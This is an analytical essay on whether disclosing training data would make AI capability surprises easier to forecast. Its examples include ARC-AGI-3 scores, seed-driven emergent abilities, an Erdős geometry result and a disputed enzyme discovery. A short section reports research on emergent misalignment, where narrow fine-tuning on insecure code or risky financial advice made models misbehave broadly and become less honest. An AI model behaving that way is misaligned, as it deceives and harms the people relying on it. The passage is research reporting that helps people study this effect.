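The two columns differ in the software that connects the model to the game. The standard setup is the same for every company, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The developer's setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises old material when the conversation gets too long. This setup added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score. It also changes the ranking, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra in one column and trails it in the other.

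OpenAI had found the same effect in July without changing the model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that preserving reasoning and summarising raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning preserved, so the standard setup removed something they had learned to rely on. A forecaster who knew this detail of post-training could have predicted that the standard scores would understate what the models could do.

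Better software around the model can add even more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99% this way without retraining. But anyone can study the public games while writing such software, and it may not carry over to other games. When ARC Prize tested a setup that researchers had built around three public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game but stayed at 0% on another.

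An entry to the 2026 ARC Prize competition suggests that software can also help on unfamiliar games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open-weight Qwen model that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The system kept files of confirmed and rejected rules, reused them as it played, and did not train on the test games. One of the selected submissions used parameters trained by reinforcement learning, so software may not account for all of the result.

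Software can't explain the whole rise, however. In the standard setup, OpenAI's score went from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, and that 55-point gain came from the model.

### Did developers train for it?

Developers could have trained on games like these without seeing any of the private ones. In the method the technical report describes, a developer has a model invent similar tasks, solve them and check the solutions automatically. The developer then trains on the successful reasoning and repeats the process, potentially for millions of tasks. The foundation believes something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark, "either incidentally or intentionally".

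Its published evidence is a passage of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3. Those benchmarks represent colours as numbers, and the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code. This is strong evidence that Gemini 3 had seen material about the benchmark, but weak evidence that it was trained on invented tasks, since the benchmark's first version has been public since 2019 and the model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages.

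One developer, OpenAI, confirmed such training. Its o3 model scored 75.7% on the first version in December 2024, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* states that OpenAI had trained it on the benchmark's public training tasks, which the rules allowed. ARC Prize had not tested an o3 that hadn't been trained on those tasks, so nobody could tell how many points they added.

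In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says its changes to the test settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". This statement is about the software, so it leaves open whether the training tasks included similar games. ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization", though not artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize intends its official leaderboard for systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark. It can enforce this for the test software, which it runs itself, but it can't inspect a developer's training tasks.

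The model's other scores offer some indirect evidence, since training on puzzle games alone should have improved little else. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 64.6% to 22.4% on scientific work in a terminal and by 41.4% to 18.1% on AutomationBench. Its lead was less than 2 points on graduate-level science questions and on one set of programming tasks. The improvement therefore extended to several kinds of long task in which a model acts and responds to results, which favours a general cause. But OpenAI mentions "targeted training for professional environments", and training on separate sets of tasks for games, terminals and office work would produce the same pattern.

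The model's performance without explicit reasoning is also ambiguous. In OpenAI's setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none". The technical report argues that a model trained on a dense sample of similar tasks has less need to adapt during the test. A high score with little reasoning would fit such a model, but it would also fit one that learns quickly from the game's responses.

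### What would settle the question

To separate the effect of training for these games from general improvement, an outsider would need to know whether the developer had trained the model on games with hidden rules, how closely those games resembled ARC-AGI-3, and whether the developer added them after the benchmark came out. The number of games would be less useful without the number of attempts and the model's success rate at the start and end of training. The most informative disclosure would be the ARC-AGI-3 score of a version trained without those games, like the comparison Moonshot published for hacking.

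Outsiders could write new games without the developer's help that share the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 but not its format, such as games in text instead of coloured cells. If GPT-6 Astra's 55-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard setup mostly disappeared on these games, the lead probably came from preparation for the format. If the lead remained, a broader cause would be more plausible, though the developer might have trained on many formats.

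OpenAI ran a test of this kind on its models' hacking skills because it was concerned the models had seen old software flaws in training. On the original benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. On flaws from the previous three months, they scored 39.0% and 5.5%. Astra's lead grew from 21.5 points to 33.5, so memory of old flaws can't account for most of it, though practice at exploiting other flaws still could.

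## Surprises that the training data does not explain

Only OpenAI knows whether it trained GPT-6 Astra on puzzle games. This suggests a test for any capability surprise. If people with access to the training data were also surprised, secrecy about the data can't be why outsiders were surprised.

The test can also set an upper limit on the share of surprise that undisclosed data explains. In a hypothetical case, outsiders miss a benchmark score by 25 points, and the developer, who knows the data, the training budget and the results of trial runs, misses it by 20. All that information reduces the error by only 5 points. A description of the data alone would probably reduce it by no more than that, so undisclosed data explains at most 5/25, or 20%, of the surprise. This limit assumes that both forecasters are equally skilled and that more information never makes a forecast worse, though it sometimes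 does.

A developer can also have the data without knowing what is in it. OpenAI accidentally included parts of BIG-bench in GPT-4's training set, and Moonshot had to investigate where K3.1 Pro's hacking skill came from. When an ability surprises its developer, the training data may still have caused it, but secrecy doesn't explain the surprise.

### What developers failed to foresee

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, argues that developers can predict a model's average error but not its individual abilities, much as seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so the model's score on it can change quickly while the average error changes slowly.

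GPT-3's jump in arithmetic is one example. On three-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% of sums right and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. OpenAI trained both on the same mix of data, so a list of sources would have been the same for each. All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the jump, but even with a better scoring method, a forecaster would have needed to know how the ability grows with model size.

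The Anthropic researchers reported a surprise of their own when they tried using GPT-3-like models as simple recommendation systems, like those that suggest products to shoppers. Larger models were increasingly good at this with very little training data for the task. The researchers warned that developers may release a model without knowing most of what it can do, because some abilities appear only when somebody types the right input.

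A year later OpenAI made a successful forecast for GPT-4 that also shows where such forecasts stop working. For the programming problems in HumanEval, it fitted

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, C is training compute, and α and k are constants. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the left side. A problem that a small model solves 1% of the time would then have a pass rate of 10% after one increase, 32% after two and 56% after three. But if a small model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero, which has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and predicted most of them well, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

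OpenAI gave a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example of what remains hard to predict. A model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in all the worked examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose. The model then gets a case in which a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. Suppose someone took a bet with a 90% chance of losing $10 and a 10% chance of winning $50, and won. The expected value was 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 10 = −$4, so the right answer is that the bet was a mistake. A model that has only picked up the pattern in the examples will answer that the bet was worth taking because it won.

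Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. We can't count this as a recorded forecasting error by OpenAI, because it published no forecast for the task and other researchers had recently seen a similar reversal. Still, anyone who extended the earlier trend would have got even the direction of the change wrong. A list of training datasets would not have corrected that prediction, because it doesn't show how large a model has to be before it stops following the misleading pattern.

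Developers' later statements suggest that they foresee the general pace of progress better than particular abilities. When OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a model had settled a famous geometry problem, it called the progress "not unexpected". Todd's comparison supports this, since he found company leaders slightly too optimistic overall. But nobody had set out to train the hacking skill that Moonshot reported in October.

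Developers' recollections of whether they expected a result are weak evidence. Their advance forecasts, compared with outsiders' forecasts of the same scores, would be much better evidence. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs and hoped others would do the same.

### Different models from the same data

Even a perfect description of the data may not determine what a model can do. Training starts from random parameter values, and developers usually shuffle the order of the data. A number called the random seed controls both. In most scaling studies, researchers train one model of each size, so they can't tell whether a jump came from the size or from the seed.

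*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that trained hundreds of small models at each size, changing only the seed. In one experiment, 200 models of each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, most models either got most of the longer sums right or failed most of them, with few in between. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the score of a typical model jumped once the successful group became the larger one.

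There was also a true threshold in depth, since models with a single processing layer never handled the longer sums, however wide that layer was. Highly successful models first appeared at three layers, though most three-layer models still did not succeed. Someone who trained only one model per size could therefore easily have put the threshold too high.

Zhao and colleagues also scored each model by its highest loss on any token of the correct answer, which can change smoothly, unlike a right-or-wrong mark. The two groups remained, which is evidence against the view that sudden jumps come only from the scoring rule.

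In another experiment, which also varied the data, researchers took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, reset its final layers to random values, and continued training it on a mixture of news and practice questions for MMLU. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% practice questions, most of the models scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25%, the score from guessing, or higher. With 10%, some failed completely while others scored 25% or more. A forecaster who knew exactly what the models in the 10% group were trained on still couldn't have known whether a new one would fail or score at least 25%.

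Two models can even learn conflicting rules from the same text. To turn "The dog that can bark has slept" into a question, an English speaker moves "has", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front. A learner who had seen only simpler sentences might think the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb, which produces "Can the dog that bark has slept?" Zhao and colleagues trained models on questions that fit both rules, along with other sentences that favoured one or the other. When 90% of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, most six-layer models applied it perfectly to new sentences, but some got every one wrong. Both groups still appeared when all of those other sentences favoured the correct rule.

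These models were small, and the Qwen experiment only imitated independent training runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), a follow-up, used ordinary language models from the Pythia family, with ten random starts at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared suddenly and at random points in training, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for the task. Nobody has published hundreds of repeated runs at the scale of a leading commercial model. Larger models succeed more reliably on any given task, so chance may matter little in a leading model except for abilities it has only just become big enough to learn.

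This randomness limits how much any data disclosure could explain. In an invented example, a planned model has a 70% chance of learning a skill and scoring 80%, and a 30% chance of not learning it and scoring zero. A forecaster who knows these odds from the data predicts 80% and is wrong by 80 points 30% of the time, for an average error of 24 points. A forecaster who doesn't know the data expects failure, so they predict zero and are wrong by 80 points 70% of the time, for an average error of 56 points. The share of surprise explained by the data is therefore 1 − 24/56, or 57%. Reading the data more closely couldn't raise that share, because the remaining error comes from the random seed. The better-informed forecaster should give the odds instead of a single score.

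### Narrow training with broad effects

Training data can cause surprises even when researchers know exactly what is in it. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. This effect, called emergent misalignment, concerns behaviour rather than capability, but it is the clearest demonstration that a small set of examples can have effects far outside its subject.

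*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. A full list of the fine-tuning examples would have contained only financial advice, and a reader who had never heard of emergent misalignment would have expected the model to give bad financial advice and little else.

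Such a reader still doesn't know how training on one thing changes another, and no developer is keeping that knowledge secret. Some of the missing information is also in the model. Narrow fine-tuning makes the answers to some questions much worse than the answers to others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict this pattern from the model's internal activity on the test questions before the fine-tuning. A forecaster could make that measurement on an open-weight model without knowing its pretraining data.

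Capabilities can spread in a similar way. For example, training on Zou and colleagues' terminal tasks also tripled a model's score on office work. In such cases, forecasters struggle to predict how far a dataset's effect will spread, and a precise description of the dataset may not help much.

### A result that was in no training document

The geometry problem that OpenAI's model settled dates from 1946, when the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a more carefully spaced grid that gives

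n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed with him.

The model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a positive constant. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. This adds little to the exponent, but the amount stays fixed as n grows, whereas in earlier constructions it shrank.

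The model can't have copied this result from its training data, because nobody had found it. If anything, earlier work suggested the opposite, because mathematicians had proved the conjecture for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane and took this as evidence that it was true.

The new proof's tools, however, come from algebraic number theory, and papers and textbooks on that subject were almost certainly in the training data. Forecasters could have assumed so without any disclosure. Erdős's grid relies on numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new proof replaces these with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries, and uses established theory to show that the right systems exist. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew these ideas well but were very surprised that they had consequences for plane geometry.

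Combinations of techniques are hard to forecast from a list of the techniques because there are so many of them. If a model has learned 1,000 techniques, there are 499,500 ways to pair them and about 166 million ways to choose three. Few of these combinations are useful, and nobody knows in advance which ones would solve an open problem, so even a developer with a complete list would have to run the model to find out.

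The model's skill at finding and carrying out such a combination may depend on data that outsiders haven't seen. OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives a similar description. But a general-purpose model's training can still include a great many mathematics problems. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the training data, which could include a few thousand commissioned proofs or none. The same uncertainty applies to the Riemann proof.

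If OpenAI's model did train on commissioned proofs, a forecaster who knew only that would probably have expected it to be better at mathematics in general, but would have had no reason to single out Erdős's conjecture.

Part of the surprise also comes from considering only one problem. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced the success. If a model has an independent 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems, it has a 63% chance of solving at least one. A forecaster who gave this conjecture a 1% chance could have been right about the model and still been astonished by the news.

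Mathematics also suits this kind of search because a wrong proof is relatively easy to reject. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent discoveries with AI have come in areas where verification is fairly fast. Fast checking helps with reinforcement learning. It also helps after training, when researchers can run the model many times and discard the failures, which requires no special data.

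### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

Sometimes people dispute even whether a result was new to the model. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported a find in the DNA of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 copies of Claude had searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed these to 20 candidates for people to read about. One was a known kind of enzyme that sits beside a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

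Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They hadn't published this work, but they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), drawing on his interview with the New York Times, recounts that Mestre worried Anthropic had used the information to train later models. If that had happened, the discovery would be a striking example of undisclosed training data producing an apparent capability.

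Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. It also said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. This denial covers both of the obvious ways the Copenhagen work could have reached the project. Mestre doesn't claim that Anthropic took his work deliberately, and says he can't demonstrate it. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre finds it more plausible that people and existing scientific knowledge played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic's account implies.

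Anthropic's technical report provides some evidence that Claude noticed the pattern for itself. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that the session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The repeats were in the sequences Claude was reading, so it didn't need to remember them from anyone's draft. However, this doesn't rule out that something in its training made these enzymes seem worth a closer look.

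Anthropic says that one team handles everything from training Claude in biology to running the laboratory experiments. Even if Anthropic is right about user transcripts, Claude's skill at spotting odd repeats could still come from biological training material that the company has not described.

The size of the capability surprise is unclear because nobody seems to have recorded a forecast for this kind of search. Some biologists thought the feat was modest. One, quoted in *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. The bioengineer Seth Shipman told the New York Times that many researchers already knew about these systems.

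Outsiders can't settle the question because Mestre's drafts and Anthropic's training data are both private. An auditor with access to both could search the training data for phrases from the drafts, or for "jumbotrons", the team's nickname for the enzymes. A match would be strong evidence for Mestre's original worry. Finding none would support Anthropic, though a search could miss a paraphrase.

Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team told Claude about the repeats. If that model picked out the same system, the team's conversations can't have been necessary. If it didn't, the reason might be that the older model is weaker. Outsiders could give the same DNA to an open-weight model released before then. A success would show that the discovery didn't require the Copenhagen team's unpublished work, but not whether Claude had learned from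 it.

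## Whether knowing the data would improve outside forecasts

We can't calculate how much of the surprise over the CRISPR-like discovery comes from undisclosed data, but open models are easier to study. Many come with some description of their training data, so researchers can predict their benchmark scores with and without that description and compare the errors.

Liu and colleagues made nearly this comparison in the study that estimated data composition from unprompted output. Their comparison is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how much capability surprise undisclosed training data explains.

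### Predicting the scores of 92 open models

For each model, the researchers recorded the numbers of parameters and training tokens, design details, and the shares of web pages, code and three other broad kinds of text in its pretraining data. They also recorded features of text the model generated unprompted. For each benchmark, they then built a basic predictor that used only the parameter and token counts, and a full predictor that could also use everything else they had recorded.

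They tested both predictors by cross-validation. They divided the models into three groups, fitted the predictors to two groups and predicted the scores of the third, then repeated this for the other groups. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual scores, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Error from guessing the median score | Error of basic predictor | Error of full predictor | Share explained |
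|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada | Guessing the last word of a passage | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 12.26 | 3.93 | 3.18 | 19% |
| GSM-8K | Grade-school mathematics | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| MMLU (five examples in the prompt) | Questions in 57 subjects | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 | 11% |

The last column gives the share explained. For HumanEval, it is 1 − 6.93/8.08, or 14%. Across the benchmarks, the share ranged from 3% on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, to 28% on Lambada.

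Size and token count matter much more than the other features. On MMLU, they reduce the error by 8.28 points compared with guessing the median, and the other features reduce it by only another 0.43. But token count is also a fact about the training data, and outsiders often know neither figure for a closed model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 recent models, only 25 of which had disclosed parameter counts. A developer that published size, token count and composition together would help outsiders more than the last column suggests.

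### Why the true share could be higher or lower

Some of the improvement comes from information other than disclosed data. The full predictor also used each model's design, though most design choices had little influence on its predictions. It also used features of the model's output, which anyone can measure on an open-weight model without the developer's help.

The way the researchers chose features may also exaggerate the improvement. They added features one at a time and kept each only if it lowered the error, so the full predictor was unlikely to do worse than the basic one. The improvement persisted over 50 repetitions with different random splits, but every repetition used the same 92 models. Random splits also mix old and new models, so a predictor can learn from models that came out after the one it is predicting, which real forecasters can't do.

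Other limits of the study suggest the true share could be higher. Its five categories are too broad to reveal small specialised collections, such as OpenAI's chess games. An average over 92 models is also weak evidence about the few exceptional ones, which cause most surprises. If knowing the data removed 20 points of error for one model and none for the other 91, the average error would fall by only about 0.2 points.

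The models date from 2019 to 2024, and none had gone through post-training, so the study can't measure the value of knowing a developer's RL environments. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of that value. In its benchmark of 682 real training runs, language models received the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, a description and some of the code, and had to predict the rest. On the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model's error was 66% lower than that of a forecast that repeats the last value. A curve-fitting program given only the numbers reduced the error by 62%, so the extra information made little difference.

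On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the figures were 43% and 13%. About a third of that 30-point advantage came from reading the description and code, so without them the language model would have removed about 33% of the error instead of 43%. By the formula for the share explained, the description and code account for roughly 1 − 0.57/0.67, or 15%, of the error that would remain without them. However, the descriptions cover much more than data, and outsiders don't see the first fifth of a company's training run.

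Liu and colleagues' method is also poorly suited to forecasting larger models. It uses decision trees, which sort models into groups by size, token count and so on, and predict from the scores in each group. The trees were fitted to models with up to about 100 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens. Beyond that range, their predictions stop changing, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would get the same forecast as an otherwise identical one trained on 3 trillion.

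### Predicting the effect of a data mixture from small models

To forecast a model larger than any existing one, researchers need a formula that they can extend. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, found one for data composition. It predicts a model's loss on text of kind i from the share r of each kind of text in its training data:

loss on kind i = c_i + k_i × exp(t_i1 r_1 + t_i2 r_2 + …)

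Here c_i is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and k_i sets the size of the rest. Each t_ij measures how training on text of kind j affects the loss on kind i. It is negative if the training lowers that loss and positive if it raises it. Most kinds of text had little effect on each other, but dialogue lowered the loss on internet text, and code and mathematics raised the loss on prose.

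Suppose the loss on code is 1 + 2 × exp(−3r), where r is the share of code in the training data and the other numbers are invented. Raising that share from 0 to 10% lowers the loss by 0.52, but raising it from 50% to 60% lowers it by only 0.12. Knowing whether a developer used any code would therefore help an outsider more than knowing the exact share in a mixture that is already about half code.

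Ye and colleagues fitted the law to 24 mixtures of web pages, books and code and used it to predict the loss on eight others. The average error on code was 0.04, compared with 0.88 for always guessing halfway between the highest and lowest losses.

The law holds for one model size and one length of training, so they combined it with scaling laws for both. They trained models of 70 million to 410 million parameters for 30 billion tokens on 20 mixtures. From these runs they predicted the best mixture for a billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. A model trained on that mixture did about as well as they estimated a model trained on the standard mixture would do after 48% more training.

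Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, extended this approach to benchmark scores. Their law, called CAMEL, lets the effect of the mixture depend on the size of the model:

loss = C + Σ K_i / (s_i^α_i × M^β_i)

where M is the model's size, s_i is the share of the training data that belongs to an underlying kind of text i, and the other symbols are constants to fit. A second formula converts the losses on many sets of text into a benchmark score. They fitted the law to models with up to 7 billion parameters and used it to choose a mid-training mixture for one with 55 billion.

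They also trained the 55-billion-parameter model on mixtures chosen by four other methods, using the same five kinds of data. Its MMLU score ranged only from 56.6% to 57.9%, but its HumanEval score ranged from 35.3% to 45.1%. An outsider who knew everything about this model except how much of each kind of data it was trained on could therefore be wrong by about 10 points on HumanEval and 1 on MMLU. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so chance may account for several of the 10 points.

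According to CAMEL, the best data mixture for a larger model contains more general knowledge and less mathematics and code. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) also found that the best mixture changes with scale. It used small runs to calculate the best mixture for a model with 700 million parameters, and at that size the calculated mixture beat the one that was best for 200 million. But according to *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), the popular RegMix method assumes that the ranking of mixtures mostly stays the same as models grow.

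Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often the ranking of datasets stays the same as models get larger. They trained 1,050 models on 25 public datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to a billion parameters. When one dataset produced a better model than another at 150 million parameters, it also did so at a billion about 80% of the time. Eight methods based on scaling laws were no more accurate for the same compute.

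An outsider can use these methods only with the training data or a large sample of it. If a developer published only the share of each type of data, the outsider would have to train the small models on public code and web pages, and the forecast would miss anything unusual about the developer's data.

### From training loss to task performance

A forecast of loss still has to become a forecast of what the model can do, and that step also depends on the training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared the loss of more than 6,000 saved copies of models on general text with their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. For models trained on the same data, the points fell close to a curve of the form

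task loss = K × (text loss − E_text)^κ + E_task

where E_text and E_task are the lowest losses that training on that data could reach, and K and κ are constants.

Changing the pretraining data moved the models to a clearly different curve. Changing the model size or training settings had almost no effect on the curve, and neither did replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a very different design. Two models with the same loss on general text can therefore perform differently on a task because of their training data, and an outsider who knew only the losses could not predict which would do better.

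However, a lower loss on the right answers doesn't always mean that a model answers more questions correctly. One Mamba model never beat chance on the harder ARC questions, yet its loss on them followed the curve throughout. The researchers' own models were also small, with about 420 million parameters.

### How often forecasts fail even when the data is known

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed an earlier study of models trained on public data. Performance on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy or flat to show a usable trend. Even a forecaster who knew all the training data would have had no reliable trend to extend for most of these tasks.

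Researchers' small choices also affected the results. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on the C4 dataset, models trained on RedPajama looked better than models trained on C4 at the same loss on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used some of the same datasets. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options.

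Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They predict accuracy directly from training compute C, without going through the loss:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

Researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, some on C4 and others on a mixture of 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematics. They fitted a formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scored zero. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM-8K.

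The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data mixture the same as they scaled up, chose popular benchmarks, and left out runs that scored within 5 points of chance, which removes many of the cases where Lourie and colleagues found no trend. The success of Krajewski and colleagues shows that someone who controls the training recipe can forecast well over a modest range.

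Outsiders don't control the training mixture, and a written description of it would not make their forecasts as accurate as those of people who do. In Krajewski and colleagues' formula, the mixture affects only the constants A and α, which they found by training models on the data. An outsider who knew only that the data was 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematics would have to guess both constants.

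### Before release

How much disclosure helps also depends on what an outsider wants to predict and when. Developers that describe their data usually do so when they release the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's practice problems, so even a detailed description comes too late to reduce the error in an earlier forecast. Before release, the forecaster has only the description of the previous model.

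Forecasters also have some substitutes for knowing the training data. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) tested whether language models could predict how well named AI systems would do on a benchmark. The models correctly ordered 77% to 80% of pairs of systems without seeing any of the systems' answers. They were less accurate on systems released after their own training data ended, which is the harder test, but still more accurate than assuming that newer systems are stronger.

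### After release

Once a model is out, outsiders can test it, and a few test results improve forecasts more than a broad description of the data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used earlier models' scores and a few of each model's own scores to predict the remaining scores of 27 models. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These errors are somewhat understated because the known scores count as perfect predictions. Still, going from one known score to five cut the median error by 4.4 points, while the extra features in Liu and colleagues' study cut error by at most 2.7 points on any benchmark. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and measures of error.

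Data from the developer might improve forecasts of how well a model will do in a particular language. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on matching mathematics problems in 15 languages. Features such as a language's number of pages in Common Crawl and its grammatical distance from English accounted for 92% of the variation in how hard the languages were overall, but only 23% of the variation in which models did unusually well or badly in which languages. Public information can therefore predict that models will do worse in Marathi than in English, but it is a poor guide to which model will do worst in Marathi.

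The composition of each model's own data probably explains part of the remainder. OLMo 2, whose pretraining data is about 90% English, scored 41.7 points higher in English than in the other languages on average. EuroLLM, with about 50% English, scored 7.0 points higher, and Apertus, with about 40%, scored 20.7 points lower. But data composition can't be the whole reason. The largest Apertus model got only 23% of the English problems right when its size implied about 75%, even though English is probably the largest language in its data. Here too, testing was a good substitute for disclosure. Testing a model on ten kinds of problem in a new language reduced the average forecast error from 6.0 points to 4.2.

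Disclosure is more useful for explaining a score than for predicting the next one. If a developer described the training data relevant to a test, outsiders could train other models on similar data, without guessing what to use, and see whether the developer's lead disappeared.

### Next year's models

A series of disclosures would let outsiders track how a developer's data changes from year to year, as they already do with compute. But they would still have to predict the next model's data to forecast its capabilities.

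In an invented example, every doubling of a developer's private collection of mathematics problems adds 4 points to a benchmark score. Last year the collection doubled and the score rose from 56% to 60%. A forecaster who knows this expects another doubling and predicts 64%. One who has seen only the scores extends the trend and also predicts 64%. The developer then makes the collection eight times as large, which is three doublings, and the model scores 72%. Both forecasts are 8 points too low, so knowing the past data did not make the surprise any smaller.

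Someone who had known about the planned purchase could have predicted 72% only if they also knew that a doubling adds 4 points. Outsiders can best estimate that effect from past disclosures. More disclosures would improve the estimate, provided that developers reported the same facts each year and each doubling kept having a similar effect.

### Which facts would help most

Knowing what data a developer plans to buy would probably improve pre-release forecasts most, because outsiders could learn this early enough, but nobody has tested it. Purchase plans could also mislead forecasters, as the market for RL environments would have misled them about mathematics in 2026. To be useful, a plan would have to cover what the developer makes itself as well as what it buys.

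Benchmark overlap, or how closely the training material resembles particular tests, would be the most useful fact for interpreting scores after release. In the experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, knowing about task preparation would have removed roughly 82% of the average error on MMLU, compared with the 11% removed by Liu and colleagues' extra features. The true difference is probably smaller, because the 82% is for the average of a group of models and the 11% is for individual models, but it is still likely to be large.

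Developers would also have to report overlap for each benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that existing ways of selecting data needed 1.8 to 2.8 times as much compute to match the performance gained by selecting web pages that resembled a set of benchmarks. Selecting for a single benchmark often lowered scores on the others. A forecaster told only that a developer "optimised for benchmarks" wouldn't know which predictions to raise, or by how much, and might overshoot, as the AI Digest respondents did on SWE-bench Verified.

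A list of RL task categories would show which fields a developer was working on. For forecasting performance on long tasks in a terminal or an office program, it may be more informative than anything about pretraining. But without success rates, forecasters could tell where to expect improvement but not how much to expect.

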